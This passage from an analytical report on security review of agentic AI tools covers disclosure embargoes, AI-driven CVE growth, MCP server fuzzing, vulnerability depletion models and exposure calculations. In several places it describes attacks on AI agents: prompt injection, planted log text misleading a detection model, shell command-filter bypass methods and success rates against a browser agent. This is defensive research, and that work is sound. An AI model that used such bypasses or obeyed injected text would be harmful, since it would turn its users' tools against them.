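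The length of the embargo is more controversial. Anand argues that the usual 90 days no longer makes sense, because if ten honest researchers find the same flaw, others have probably found it and kept quiet. That may have happened with the PHP flaw that three parties reported in October 2026. Lbath and colleagues note that attackers tried to use it before the embargo ended, though a leak could also explain this. Either way, a shorter embargo would have helped, provided a fix was ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's case as a call for faster patches and releases. This has some support from earlier research by Sarabi and colleagues, who found that the vendor's speed matters more than how promptly users update. OpenClaw's maintainers release several versions a week, so they could probably manage with an embargo of a few days.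 But if a vendor needs three months to test a fix, ending the embargo early would expose its users to a publicly known flaw before the fix is ready.

Finally, a maker or owner can turn off the affected feature until a fix is ready. The maker of a hosted tool can do this for everyone in minutes. Each owner of a self-hosted tool has to do it themselves, but changing a setting may be quicker and less risky than installing a rushed update. If the flaw is in an assistant's connection to one chat platform, the owner can disconnect that platform and keep using the others. Turning off a feature may be the only quick protection against a newly discovered prompt injection, since a patch to the model is unlikely to arrive within days. The owner of an email assistant could stop it from sending messages for a week and still have it sort invoices.

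## Whether more analysis leaves fewer flaws

AI has clearly increased the number of flaws found. People hopeful about automated analysis also expect each repair to leave fewer for attackers, but that is much less certain, particularly in agentic tools, because their makers keep adding code and one design mistake can produce new flaws for as long as anyone keeps looking.

### What AI adds to the search

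The number of CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The number of distinct finders credited in them rose 2.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues found that the growth sped up during 2026, with the monthly count rising from 4,302 records in January to 16,949 in October.

In 2025, 268 records listed an AI system as the finder, compared with 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These records made up less than 3% of the 2026 total and about 4% of the increase. The true share must be higher, since most records list no tool, but nobody knows by how much.

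Some indirect evidence suggests that AI contributed to the increase. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold in any year since 2019. Records from outsiders, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, rose only 1.6-fold. Vendors always had access to their own code, so something must have made searching it easier or more urgent. But two thirds of the overall increase came from six organisations, including GitHub, Oracle and Microsoft, so a change in how a few of them issue records could explain part of it.

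The new records don't seem to be mostly for minor flaws. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026, and Lbath and colleagues also found a rise when they compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. By contrast, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, could confirm only about 5% of the raw reports they received in 2025. By October 2026, however, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports.

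### AI-assisted tests of agentic tools

Those figures cover all software. In one of the most detailed tests of agentic tools, *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) examined 273 open-source MCP servers and confirmed 253 bugs in 118 of them.

A conventional fuzzer looks for crashes, but many flaws in agentic tools don't cause one. For example, an attacker may get a tool that should read files only from one folder to return a password file from somewhere else without crashing. ToFu detects such flaws using the descriptions that MCP servers already provide to tell the model what each input is for. When a description mentions a file in the user's workspace, a language model selects, from 74 ready-made checks, one that tests whether the tool ever opens a file outside that workspace. The language model also writes the first test inputs, which a fuzzer then varies for 60 seconds per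 tool. Ordinary code decides whether the tool broke the rule, whereas many skill scanners rely on a language model's judgement.

The program produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers rejected 103 after checking them by hand and removed another 152 as duplicates. Of the remaining 253, 115 involved tools that passed hostile text through to their output, and 58 let an attacker insert text into a log. Both kinds are often less serious than the 64 that gave access to files outside the permitted folder, or the three that let an attacker run commands.

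This is a large gain in capacity. The 273 servers contain 3,405 tools, so even if all of them had been reachable, fuzzing them would have taken about 57 hours of machine time. But the researchers started with 1,404 projects that offered at least one tool, and only 273 ran well enough to test. Many of the others failed to install, crashed on startup or needed a password for an outside service. Automated testing therefore covered about a fifth of the projects, and the researchers had already excluded any with fewer than ten stars.

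A different analyser would have produced a different list. When the researchers had the model Claude Sonnet 5 review each tool, it flagged 119 servers, 71 of which ToFu had also flagged. That overlap is larger than the roughly 51 servers expected by chance, but the two lists still differ on many servers. Nobody confirmed the model's findings by hand, so some of the difference may come from its false alarms.

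Testing tools one at a time also misses flaws that appear only in combination. Our email assistant might use one tool to save an attachment's name in its notes and another to put that name into a command later. Each tool could pass its own test. Wu and Nan (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, built a program to test such sequences and ran it on 20 popular open-source agent applications. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, so a tester has to guess which ones matter. An agent with 20 tools has 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples of different tools.

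The analyser may itself be vulnerable. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute turned two coding agents against the people using them for defence. Lbath and colleagues cite another case, in which text planted in a system's logs misled a model meant to detect intrusions. Ananto and colleagues limited this danger by running their fuzzers in a sandbox and using the language model only for preparation. A company that gives its reviewing agent access to passwords and private code takes a much larger risk, and may end up with more flaws than it had before.

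### When a flaw is worth finding

Doubts about whether finding flaws does any good are older than language models. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* set out the argument in 2004.

Suppose a researcher is the first to find a flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw from the fix, and they break into machines whose owners haven't updated. Those attacks wouldn't have happened if the researcher had said nothing and nobody else had ever found the flaw. Reporting therefore helps only if somebody hostile might have found the flaw anyway.

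Let p be the chance of that, C_priv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_pub the cost of attacks after it becomes public. Reporting costs C_pub. Silence has an expected cost of p × (C_priv + C_pub). Reporting is the better choice when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret and public attacks would do equal damage, p has to be more than 50%, but if secret attacks would do three times as much damage, p only has to be more than 25%. Rescorla tilted the rule toward reporting by assuming that anyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker.

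The number of flaws in the software also limits p, which can't be higher than the share of those flaws that people will ever find. If a program has 50 flaws and people find 40 during its lifetime, p could be as high as 80%. If it has 5,000 and people find 40, p is below 1%, and fixing those 40 leaves an attacker almost as many to choose from. Searching helps most when the software has few enough flaws for people to find a large share of them.

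The rule gives very different results for hosted and self-hosted agentic tools. The maker of a hosted tool can fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so C_pub is close to zero and almost any chance of rediscovery justifies the search. With a self-hosted tool like OpenClaw, many owners update late and public attacks can do a lot of damage, so Rescorla's objection is serious. But Rescorla counted only the immediate harm from attacks and left out possible benefits of publishing a flaw, such as warning other developers about a mistake or persuading users to choose a safer tool.

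### Whether the flaws run out

If finding flaws uses up the supply, researchers should find fewer and fewer in any given release. Rescorla looked for this pattern with a standard model from software engineering, in which the rate of discovery at time t is

N × b × e^(−bt),

where N is the number of flaws at the start and b measures how quickly people find them. With 100 flaws and b at 0.5 a year, people initially find flaws at a rate of 50 a year. The rate falls to about 18 after two years and 7 after four. If the rate in the real data doesn't fall, the model can't put a limit on N, and the supply might as well be endless.

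Rescorla found no convincing fall in the rate at which flaws were discovered in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall for Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could have caused this. Because the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, Rescorla concluded that there was no good reason to believe that finding flaws was reducing the cost of attacks to victims.

Two years later, Ozment and Schechter replied in *Milk or Wine* with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. They collected 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years and searched old versions of the code to find when each first appeared. Of these, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Developers fixed 39 of those original flaws in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half, and 15 in the last. The decline was statistically strong but slow. An original flaw typically survived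 for at least 2.6 years.

OpenBSD was close to a best case, which is partly why Ozment and Schechter chose it. Its developers were known for putting security first and had already carried out a large audit. The researchers also couldn't measure how much effort went into finding flaws, so some of the decline could reflect people searching less. Early estimates of depletion can also be too optimistic. Ozment had analysed a smaller set of OpenBSD flaws in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, and later added a note that depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly than that paper had predicted.

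A longer study supports the general finding. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both became more secure over time. They also found that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. Code improves with age because people have had more time to repair it.

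This is bad news for agentic tools such as OpenClaw, whose code changes quickly. Even in OpenBSD, which released a new version only every six months, 53 of the 140 flaws were introduced after the first version studied. At least 61% of the code in the last version had not changed since the start of the study. OpenClaw's developers, by contrast, have averaged about 290 recorded changes a day, which leaves little of its code unchanged long enough to benefit from years of repair.

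Suppose, with invented figures, that new versions add 100 serious flaws a month, and analysts find and fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month. The number of flaws settles at 500, where analysts fix as many each month as new versions add. If AI doubles the analysts' rate to 40%, the number settles at 250. If AI also helps developers write twice as much code with the same density of flaws, the number returns to 500. In any such model, the number of remaining flaws depends as much on how quickly flaws arrive as on how quickly people fix them.

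Records from 2026 don't yet show flaws running out. Among bugs whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, severe ones at least ten years old were found 6 to 11 times as often between July and October 2026 as in 2025. Some practitioners think AI is clearing a backlog and that the surge will end once it has gone through existing code. That may be right for old, stable programs, but OpenClaw is only a year old and has no decades-old backlog to clear. The monthly count was still rising in October, but because people are also searching harder, the rise doesn't show how many flaws remain.

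### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depends on how likely someone else is to discover the same flaw. The 2017 estimate for flaws that somebody was keeping secret was 5.7% a year, which would make the chance about 25% over five years (1 − 0.943⁵). By Rescorla's rule, such a flaw would be worth reporting only if secret attacks did about three times as much damage as public ones.

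The 5.7% figure is uncertain. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), which assembled a dataset of more than 4,300 flaws, noted that there was little academic work on the subject. Flaws kept secret may also be unusually hard to find. When Rescorla's paper came out, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that experience had repeatedly shown that different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question.

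AI could raise the rediscovery rate just by adding searchers. If 2.6 times as many people searched independently, each as effective as before, a yearly rate of 5.7% would become about 14%. This estimate is rough because the 2.6 figure comes from growth in credited finders across all software, and the new searchers may be less effective.

But the searches probably won't be independent. Thousands of people now use the same few models, often with similar instructions, so they may well find and miss the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models wrote three versions of the same software as a safeguard against errors. Together, the versions provided only 43% of the benefit that independent ones would have, presumably because the models made some of the same mistakes. That test was about writing code, but models may also search it in similar ways. Ethiack and depthfirst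 both used AI to examine OpenClaw and found the same flaw within days of each other.

A lab with an unusually strong model may find flaws that nobody else can, but its lead probably won't last long. On security benchmarks, models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by about eight months.

A higher rediscovery rate strengthens the case for finding flaws, because keeping quiet about a flaw protects people for less time. It also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because someone else is likely to find a reported flaw sooner and might use it before the developer fixes it.

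### One mistake, many flaws

Suwansathit and colleagues trace the 77 advisories on OpenClaw's command check to one false premise, that a command's text reveals what it will do. Both sides of the argument about depletion instead treat flaws as separate items that people can remove one by one.

The shell, the program that runs commands, can interpret the same text differently from the check. OpenClaw's maintainers patched three such bypasses in late February. One exploited how the shell joins lines of text, another used a program that can act as many different programs, and the third used shortened option names. Each bypass needed its own repair, which would not have stopped the other two, and one repair required a new module.

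A mistake like this effectively gives an attacker a very large supply of flaws, because there are so many ways to write a shell command. Fixing ten variants makes little difference if hundreds more exist. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend working out how the shell will interpret a command before deciding whether to allow it, and refusing anything the check can't analyse. Refusing by default also covers variants that nobody has thought of yet. However, the tool will sometimes block harmless commands, which is one reason developers avoid this approach.

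Developers of other agents have made mistakes similar to OpenClaw's. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI found a closely related weakness in ten of the 11 popular agents it examined. Attackers could get past their command filters in five general ways, and even the more careful filters missed some of the attacks. The exception, Continue, evaluates a command in several stages and blocked every bypass in the test. It may be vulnerable to attacks that Adversa AI didn't try, but it shows that a better design is practical.

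A similar problem led to 13 advisories on the chat connectors, which trusted names that senders can change. OpenClaw's automated tests didn't catch this because one of them checked that an approved username was enough for access, as the developers had intended. After the repair, the maintainers reversed the test, so it now checks that a username isn't enough. Running the original test more often would only have confirmed that the faulty design worked as planned. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 flaws.

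Automatic repair may make this worse if AI systems fix symptoms rather than causes. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 repair tasks from real C and C++ programs. The flaws were selected because their cause lay outside the functions involved in the crash. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to between 75 and 82% when the researchers tried other inputs that trigger the same flaw, and to about half when they also checked that the program still worked properly.

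An earlier benchmark includes an example of such a repair in the programming language mruby, where one component prepared data incorrectly and another crashed when it read the data. The human developer corrected the first component. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, so similar operations could still crash and the program could silently produce wrong results.

PATCHBENCH deliberately selects flaws where this mistake is likely, so its results probably understate how well agents do on ordinary repairs. But a false premise about commands or identities also lies far from the symptoms it causes. An agent given 77 separate reports might write 77 patches that each pass their tests but leave the premise uncorrected.

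### The evidence for secure design

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by how well evidence from real use supports them. The table shows the five most relevant here. A "strong" grade requires that a defence has improved security in widespread use, confirmed over several years or by a second organisation. A "moderate" grade requires some measured result on real software. Neither grade can rest on a vendor's word alone.

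| Defence | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 | Strong |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | Tailoring an operating system's core removed 50 to 85% of its attack surface | Moderate |
| Separating parts of a program | Reports of one class of flaw in Chrome fell from nine to two in six months | Moderate |
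| Scanning one's own code with AI | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes | Moderate |
| Giving each part only the access it needs | No measured result | Weak |

Only memory-safe languages earned the top grade. In older languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Memory-safe languages prevent most such errors by design, so developers don't have to find them one at a time. The Android figure is a share, so it could also fall because other kinds of flaw became more common. Still, a drop this large over six years is hard to explain without the change of language.

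Agentic tools can't gain much from this remedy because many already have it. OpenClaw is written mainly in TypeScript, and the MCP servers that Ananto and colleagues tested use Python and JavaScript. All three languages largely prevent memory errors. The tools' flaws come from trusting the wrong name, file or command. The Android result suggests that removing the cause of a whole class of flaws can work on a large scale, but someone would have to show the same for agentic tools.

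The usual advice on prompt injection is to limit what an agent can do while it reads untrusted text. This defence belongs in the last row. Its grade is weak because Lbath and colleagues found no measurements of it, not because anyone has shown that it fails. Useful measurements would include how many attacks it prevents in everyday use and how often users switch the limits off because they get in the way. Lbath and colleagues also found no tests of the 15 defences against attackers who use language models.

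The evidence for bug-by-bug repair is also incomplete. The three vendors that scanned their code counted the fixes they shipped, but nobody knows how many flaws were left. Each fix surely helped someone, but a vendor could ship ten times as many and still end up with more flaws if its developers were adding them faster than it fixed them.

Redesign is also hard to do late. The strong evidence for memory-safe languages comes from new code, and each existing program needs its own engineering work to separate its parts. When OpenClaw's maintainers stopped accepting Telegram usernames as proof of identity, they had to write a program that converted users' existing settings to use permanent account numbers. With only a few hundred users, they could have made the same change with much less disruption.

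## How review before and after release compare in reducing harm

No published study appears to have compared how much harm review prevents before and after release for the same agentic tools. A rough comparison is still possible using how many copies contain a flaw and how long they stay vulnerable. In the example below, review before release has to catch the flaw about 61% of the time to do as much good as halving the time it takes to find it after release. That threshold varies a lot with how the tool spreads, how quickly it is updated and when attacks begin.

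### Counting exposure

Exposure here means the number of vulnerable installations multiplied by the days they stay vulnerable, so ten copies that stay vulnerable for five days add up to 50 installation-days. Expected harm is then

exposure × attack rate × loss per attack,

where the attack rate is the average number of successful attacks per vulnerable copy per day.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a self-hosted assistant gains 3,000 installations a day and every copy has the same serious flaw. Somebody finds the flaw on day 30, and the maker releases a fix the same day. New installations include the fix from then on, and half of the remaining vulnerable copies update every 14 days.

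The number of vulnerable copies grows steadily from zero to 90,000 over 30 days, averaging 45,000, which gives 1.35 million installation-days. After the fix, each copy stays vulnerable for an average of 14 ÷ ln 2, or about 20.2, more days. The 90,000 copies therefore add about 1.82 million installation-days, for a total of 3.17 million. If attackers hit one vulnerable copy in 10,000 each day and each attack cost $1,000, there would be about 317 attacks and $317,000 in losses.

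If researchers found the flaw on day 15 instead, only 45,000 copies would need the fix, and exposure would fall by about 1.92 million. If they still found it on day 30 but half of the vulnerable copies updated every day, exposure would fall by about 1.69 million. A review before release could prevent all 3.17 million, but only if it caught the flaw and the maker fixed it. The chance that both happened would need to be about 61% (1.92 ÷ 3.17) to match the earlier discovery, or about 53% to match the faster updates.

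### How often early review catches a flaw

The closest real figures come from web browsers. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Both browsers have development versions, used mostly by testers and bug hunters, and stable versions for everyone else, so a flaw caught in a development version never reaches most users.

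The researchers could assign 13,477 Chromium reports to one kind of version, and 5,325 of these (40%) concerned development versions. For Firefox, the share was 3,064 of 6,066 (51%). These shares are probably too high as estimates of how often early testing catches a flaw, because they leave out undiscovered flaws in stable versions. Even so, both are below the 53% and 61% in the example, and few makers of agentic tools have the security staff of a browser maker.

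Early versions also attract fewer outside reporters, with only 198 reporting flaws in Chromium's development versions compared with 1,297 for stable ones. Chromium's developers fixed flaws in development versions faster, taking 12 days on average compared with 81 for stable versions. Firefox showed the reverse, with averages of 103 days for development versions and 74 for stable ones. Every Chromium flaw in the data that attackers are known to have used affected stable versions. This is expected because stable versions have far more potential victims, but it also means early testing had missed the flaws that did the damage.

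AI reviewers could help catch more vulnerabilities, but spending more on them doesn't reliably improve results. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested AI agents on code changes that developers had not yet accepted. Running GPT-5.6 through a specialised security harness cost about five times as much as asking the model to review the change directly, and found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws. A different harness helped Claude Opus 5.5 find 7.7 points more, at about ten times the cost. That harness also found six of 22 flaws that all the plain reviews had missed, but each of those six reports listed more than a dozen suspected problems, so a developer would have had to pick out the real one.

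### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the break-even points change in three other cases. The last two columns show how likely review before release must be to catch the flaw to match each improvement after release.

| Case | Total exposure, in millions of installation-days | To match finding the flaw on day 15 | To match half of copies updating daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.17 | 61% | 53% |
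| Hosted tool | 1.35 | 75% | No updates needed |
| Attacks begin only after publication | 1.82 | 50% | 93% |
| Installations double every five days, reaching 90,000 on day 30 | 2.46 | 88% | 69% |

Review after release works well for a hosted tool, because a fix ends the exposure for every user on the same day. If a flaw is found in half the time, half as many users are exposed for half as long, which cuts the total exposure by three quarters.

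If attackers learn of the flaw only from the published fix, no harm occurs in the first 30 days, and the total depends almost entirely on how fast owners update. Automatic updates would then prevent almost as much harm as a perfect review before release. Real cases probably fall between this and the original example, with a low attack rate before publication and a higher one afterwards.

If the tool gained 30,000 installations a day instead of 3,000, every exposure figure would be ten times as large, but the break-even percentages would stay the same. The percentages change if growth accelerates, because most users then arrive late. Researchers who reach such a tool by day 15 can prevent nearly as much exposure as a perfect review before release. If they reach it on day 45, exposure rises to 19.7 million, eight times the figure for day 30. When growth accelerates, reviewing a tool before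 release or soon after therefore prevents much more exposure than waiting until it is famous.

Slow updates strengthen the case for review before release. If half of the remaining vulnerable copies were updated in each 28-day period, rather than each 14-day period, exposure after the fix would double to about 3.6 million installation-days. Lbath and colleagues note that a patch for software on company staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Some owners may never update. If one copy in ten stayed vulnerable for a year, those 9,000 copies alone would add about 3.3 million installation-days, more than the original total.

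The comparison changes most when no patch can remove the flaw. At 3,000 installations a day, exposure reaches about 200 million installation-days by the end of the first year, and describing the flaw on day 15 instead of day 30 makes little difference. A design review before launch with just a 1% chance of getting the maker to leave out the risky ability would prevent about 2 million installation-days on average, slightly more than finding a patchable flaw on day 15. Better models and filters can still reduce harm from prompt injection after release, but they lower the attack rate, not the number of vulnerable copies.

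### What a delay costs

The comparison so far assumes that review before release doesn't delay the launch. If it delayed the launch by two weeks, users would lose about 15 million installation-days of use over the first year, nearly five times the number of vulnerable days that a perfect review would prevent. With the attack figures above, each vulnerable day costs 10 cents on average, so the delay would be worthwhile only if a day's use of the tool were worth less than about 2 cents.

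That comparison understates the value of early review, because reviewers usually look for many flaws at once. If they removed 20 flaws as serious as this one, the break-even value would be about 42 cents a day. The maker might also avoid any delay by running the review while finishing the product, and people who had to wait could use another tool. But if an assistant saves its owner half an hour a day, a delay of several weeks would need to prevent a great deal of harm to be worthwhile.

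In economic models of software release, too, waiting until a product has fewer bugs isn't always best. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, concluded that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Under competition, the firm with the more valuable product enters earlier, with more bugs, and then invests more in patching. The published version explains that a larger market gives a vendor more reason to release early, because writing a patch costs about the same however many copies it repairs. These models cover bugs in general, though, and a hijacked email assistant can also harm people who never chose to use it.

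*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator who can require tests before approval, keep learning after it and withdraw the product if the news is bad. In the model, the regulator should approve a product earlier, and rely on learning from its use, when it has larger benefits for the rest of society. The time spent on testing before release varies widely between industries. Drugs take an average of 12 years from laboratory testing to approval in the United States, while the Boeing 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes, was in testing for less than two years. A regulator could probably order a company to withdraw a hosted agent within hours, but it couldn't withdraw copies of OpenClaw from private machines, so early approval is riskier for self-hosted tools.

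Under an approval rule, review could also take longer than the tests require. In *Judged in Hindsight*, Malladi (2020) modelled regulators who will be judged once the results are known, and found that they delay or limit approval even when they aren't waiting for new information.

### How long a maker should have to fix a flaw

In the original example, the maker fixed the flaw on the day somebody found it. If the maker took 90 days to fix it while 3,000 new people a day installed the tool, total exposure would rise from 3.17 million to about 28.9 million. A fix after 30 days would put the total at about 9.0 million. The time to fix can therefore matter more than the time to discovery when a tool is growing, although days when few attackers know of the flaw are less dangerous than days after publication.

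*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a coordinator acting for the public should keep a flaw secret before publishing it, when the vendor decides when to release a patch. In the model, the vendor typically takes longer than would be best for society, because it pays for the patch but bears only part of the losses from attacks.

For example, suppose shipping a patch after 30 days instead of 60 would cost the vendor an extra $100,000 and save users $300,000. If the vendor bears a quarter of its users' losses, such as through lost customers, hurrying saves it only $75,000, so it waits. Now suppose the coordinator will publish the flaw on day 30. Waiting until day 60 would then cost users $800,000, of which the vendor would bear $200,000, so it ships the patch by day 30 and the coordinator never has to publish an unpatched flaw.

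The best deadline in this model is therefore shorter than the vendor would like, but not zero, because the vendor needs time to make a patch. Arora and colleagues also found that a longer deadline doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by disconnecting an assistant from a vulnerable chat platform, the coordinator can set a shorter deadline, but publishing early can then hurt users who don't know how to protect themselves.

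A disclosure deadline doesn't speed up fixes from a maker who bears none of the losses. The author of an abandoned MCP server won't hurry to avoid bad publicity, so publication may warn users but probably won't produce a fix. Much like Rescorla's rule, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. AI makes that search easier, which also supports shorter deadlines where makers can meet them.

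### Staged releases and limited previews

A maker can also let a small group use the tool first. If 1,000 people tried the assistant in the example for 30 days, there would be 30,000 installation-days of exposure before the fix and about 20,000 more while they updated. That total is less than 2% of the exposure from an open launch. But the preview only helps if somebody finds the flaw during it, and the Chromium figures suggest that far fewer outsiders report flaws in early versions.

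Anthropic first offered Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, as a limited preview, arguing that internal tests couldn't reproduce the full variety of users' requests, the websites they visit and the hostile content there. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* reports that before the preview, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. When the agent worked without asking for approval, new safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. Willison called the lower figure "still a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to imagine when releasing such an agent would be a good idea.

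A small preview at least limited the number of people exposed to that failure rate. When Anthropic released a later version, it reported significant progress against an automated attacker that combined known techniques. The preview may not have caused the improvement, since the company had also changed its models and could have kept testing internally. The preview also did not prevent every problem. An outside company published the extension's fake-click flaw in July 2026, although Anthropic may have added the flawed code after the preview.

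Microsoft's Recall is a clearer case of a staged release that changed a design. Recall takes frequent pictures of the user's screen to make past activity searchable. It collects the same kind of private data as agentic tools, though it isn't one itself because it doesn't act for the user. Microsoft planned to include a preview with new PCs in June 2024. According to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, critics objected that the feature left passwords and financial information in unsecured text files. Days before the planned launch, ABC News' *Microsoft delays controversial AI Recall feature on new Windows computers* reported that volunteer testers would get it first. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* also described new protection that would decrypt the stored pictures only when needed.

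Most users therefore never received the original design, but they waited about ten months for the feature, which Microsoft postponed to October and then to April 2025. It is impossible to say how much harm this prevented, but repairing the storage would have been much harder after millions of people had started using the feature.

AI developers have also started giving their models to defenders first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Oracle's Gambit* how Mozilla used early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws before the model's public release. That was about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

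Landolt and colleagues modelled the effect as a race between a defender and an attacker. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users install gradually. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an attack. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better model raises the chance of success. They estimate that if both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average for a single flaw and the defender about 10. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the attacker's average rises to nearly 12 weeks, so the defender can usually ship a patch first.

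In the main example, which involved two flaws, the best head start for defenders was 168 days, and it reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. But that length depends on the penalty for delay, which the researchers chose from a range where a limited head start comes out best. Their success rates came from five simulated experts, all running on the same language model. The finding about the order of access seems more reliable than the 168-day figure. Giving both sides a better model at once increased attacks, while giving it to defenders first reduced them.

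The same approach could work for agentic tools if makers gave researchers and security teams a private version before the public launch. It would be less useful for open-source projects like OpenClaw, which publish their code as they write it, so attackers can read it as soon as defenders can.

### Who pays and who bears the harm

When review happens before release, the maker pays for testing and loses revenue while the product waits, and future users go without it. After release, people who earn nothing from the tool do much of the work. Researchers like Rehberger test products in their spare time, volunteer maintainers sort the reports, taxpayers fund bodies like CAISI, and owners install the updates. When an attack succeeds, most of the harm falls on the user and on people who never agreed to the risk, such as those whose messages were in the user's inbox.

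Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, argue that whoever can investigate a product's harms at the lowest cost should have the main responsibility. For digital platforms, they think this should usually be the company, because regulators find such products hard to assess. For agentic tools, who can investigate at the lowest cost probably depends on the flaw. The maker knows its harness best, but outsiders are better placed to notice problems in unusual settings.

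Companies may still do too little. In the model, when firms compete for the same market, each spends less on investigating harm than a monopolist would, because the money could help it win the market. The total can still be higher, since several firms are looking. Badly designed fines can make things worse. If a regulator can fine a company only after somebody proves harm, the company has a reason not to look for the proof. A law on agentic tools could avoid this by requiring tests and not penalising makers for the flaws they find and fix. (The model assumes products that makers can't easily change after release, so it fits lasting design weaknesses better than bugs that a patch removes.)

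Vendors that host their software bear more of the cost of defects, but this does not necessarily lead them to release safer products. *Patching the Cloud* compared them with vendors whose customers run the software themselves. In the paper's model, the best strategy for hosted vendors is to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller share of them. The larger number of flaws could therefore partly offset the reduction in exposure from instant fixes.

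Liability could make companies bear more of the harm. Henry and colleagues favour it mainly for products whose benefits go mostly to the seller and buyer, because it could discourage products that also greatly benefit others. Liability would do little about a free tool whose author has no money. Sellers of self-hosted software could instead change owners' incentives. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* proposes charging customers for the right to decide when to install security updates and giving a discount to those who accept automatic ones. The maker of a free tool can't offer a discount but could turn on automatic updates by default.

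### Where the two kinds of review work together

For a single flaw, review before release and review after release are partly substitutes, since a flaw caught before launch doesn't need to be found later. But doing both moderately well and installing updates fairly quickly may be easier than doing any one of these almost perfectly. Suppose that review before release catches 40% of serious flaws, researchers find the rest by day 15, and half of the vulnerable copies update each day. Average exposure in the example then falls by about 92%. Review before release alone would have to catch 92% of serious flaws to achieve the same reduction.

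The two kinds of review also tend to involve different people, who find different flaws. Atefi and colleagues found that Google's own staff most often reported code that accessed memory outside its allowed bounds, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory after the program had released it. Outsiders also reported more of the critical flaws. An extra month of internal testing would probably not have found the same set of flaws as the outsiders did.

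Some tests are only possible with the maker's help. When UK AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, switched off some protections so the institute could test others separately, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports and found failures that would have been much harder for an outsider to reach. Makers can offer this kind of access before a launch and continue it afterwards, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent.

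Findings from use can also improve the next review before release. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies decisions where important information appears only after an activity has begun and undoing it is costly. An agentic tool fits that description when it first launches, but its maker then releases new versions every few weeks and can apply what it has learned to each one. OpenClaw's maintainers did this when they reversed their test for usernames, so that the project now checks each new version before release for a flaw that people had reported in an earlier one.
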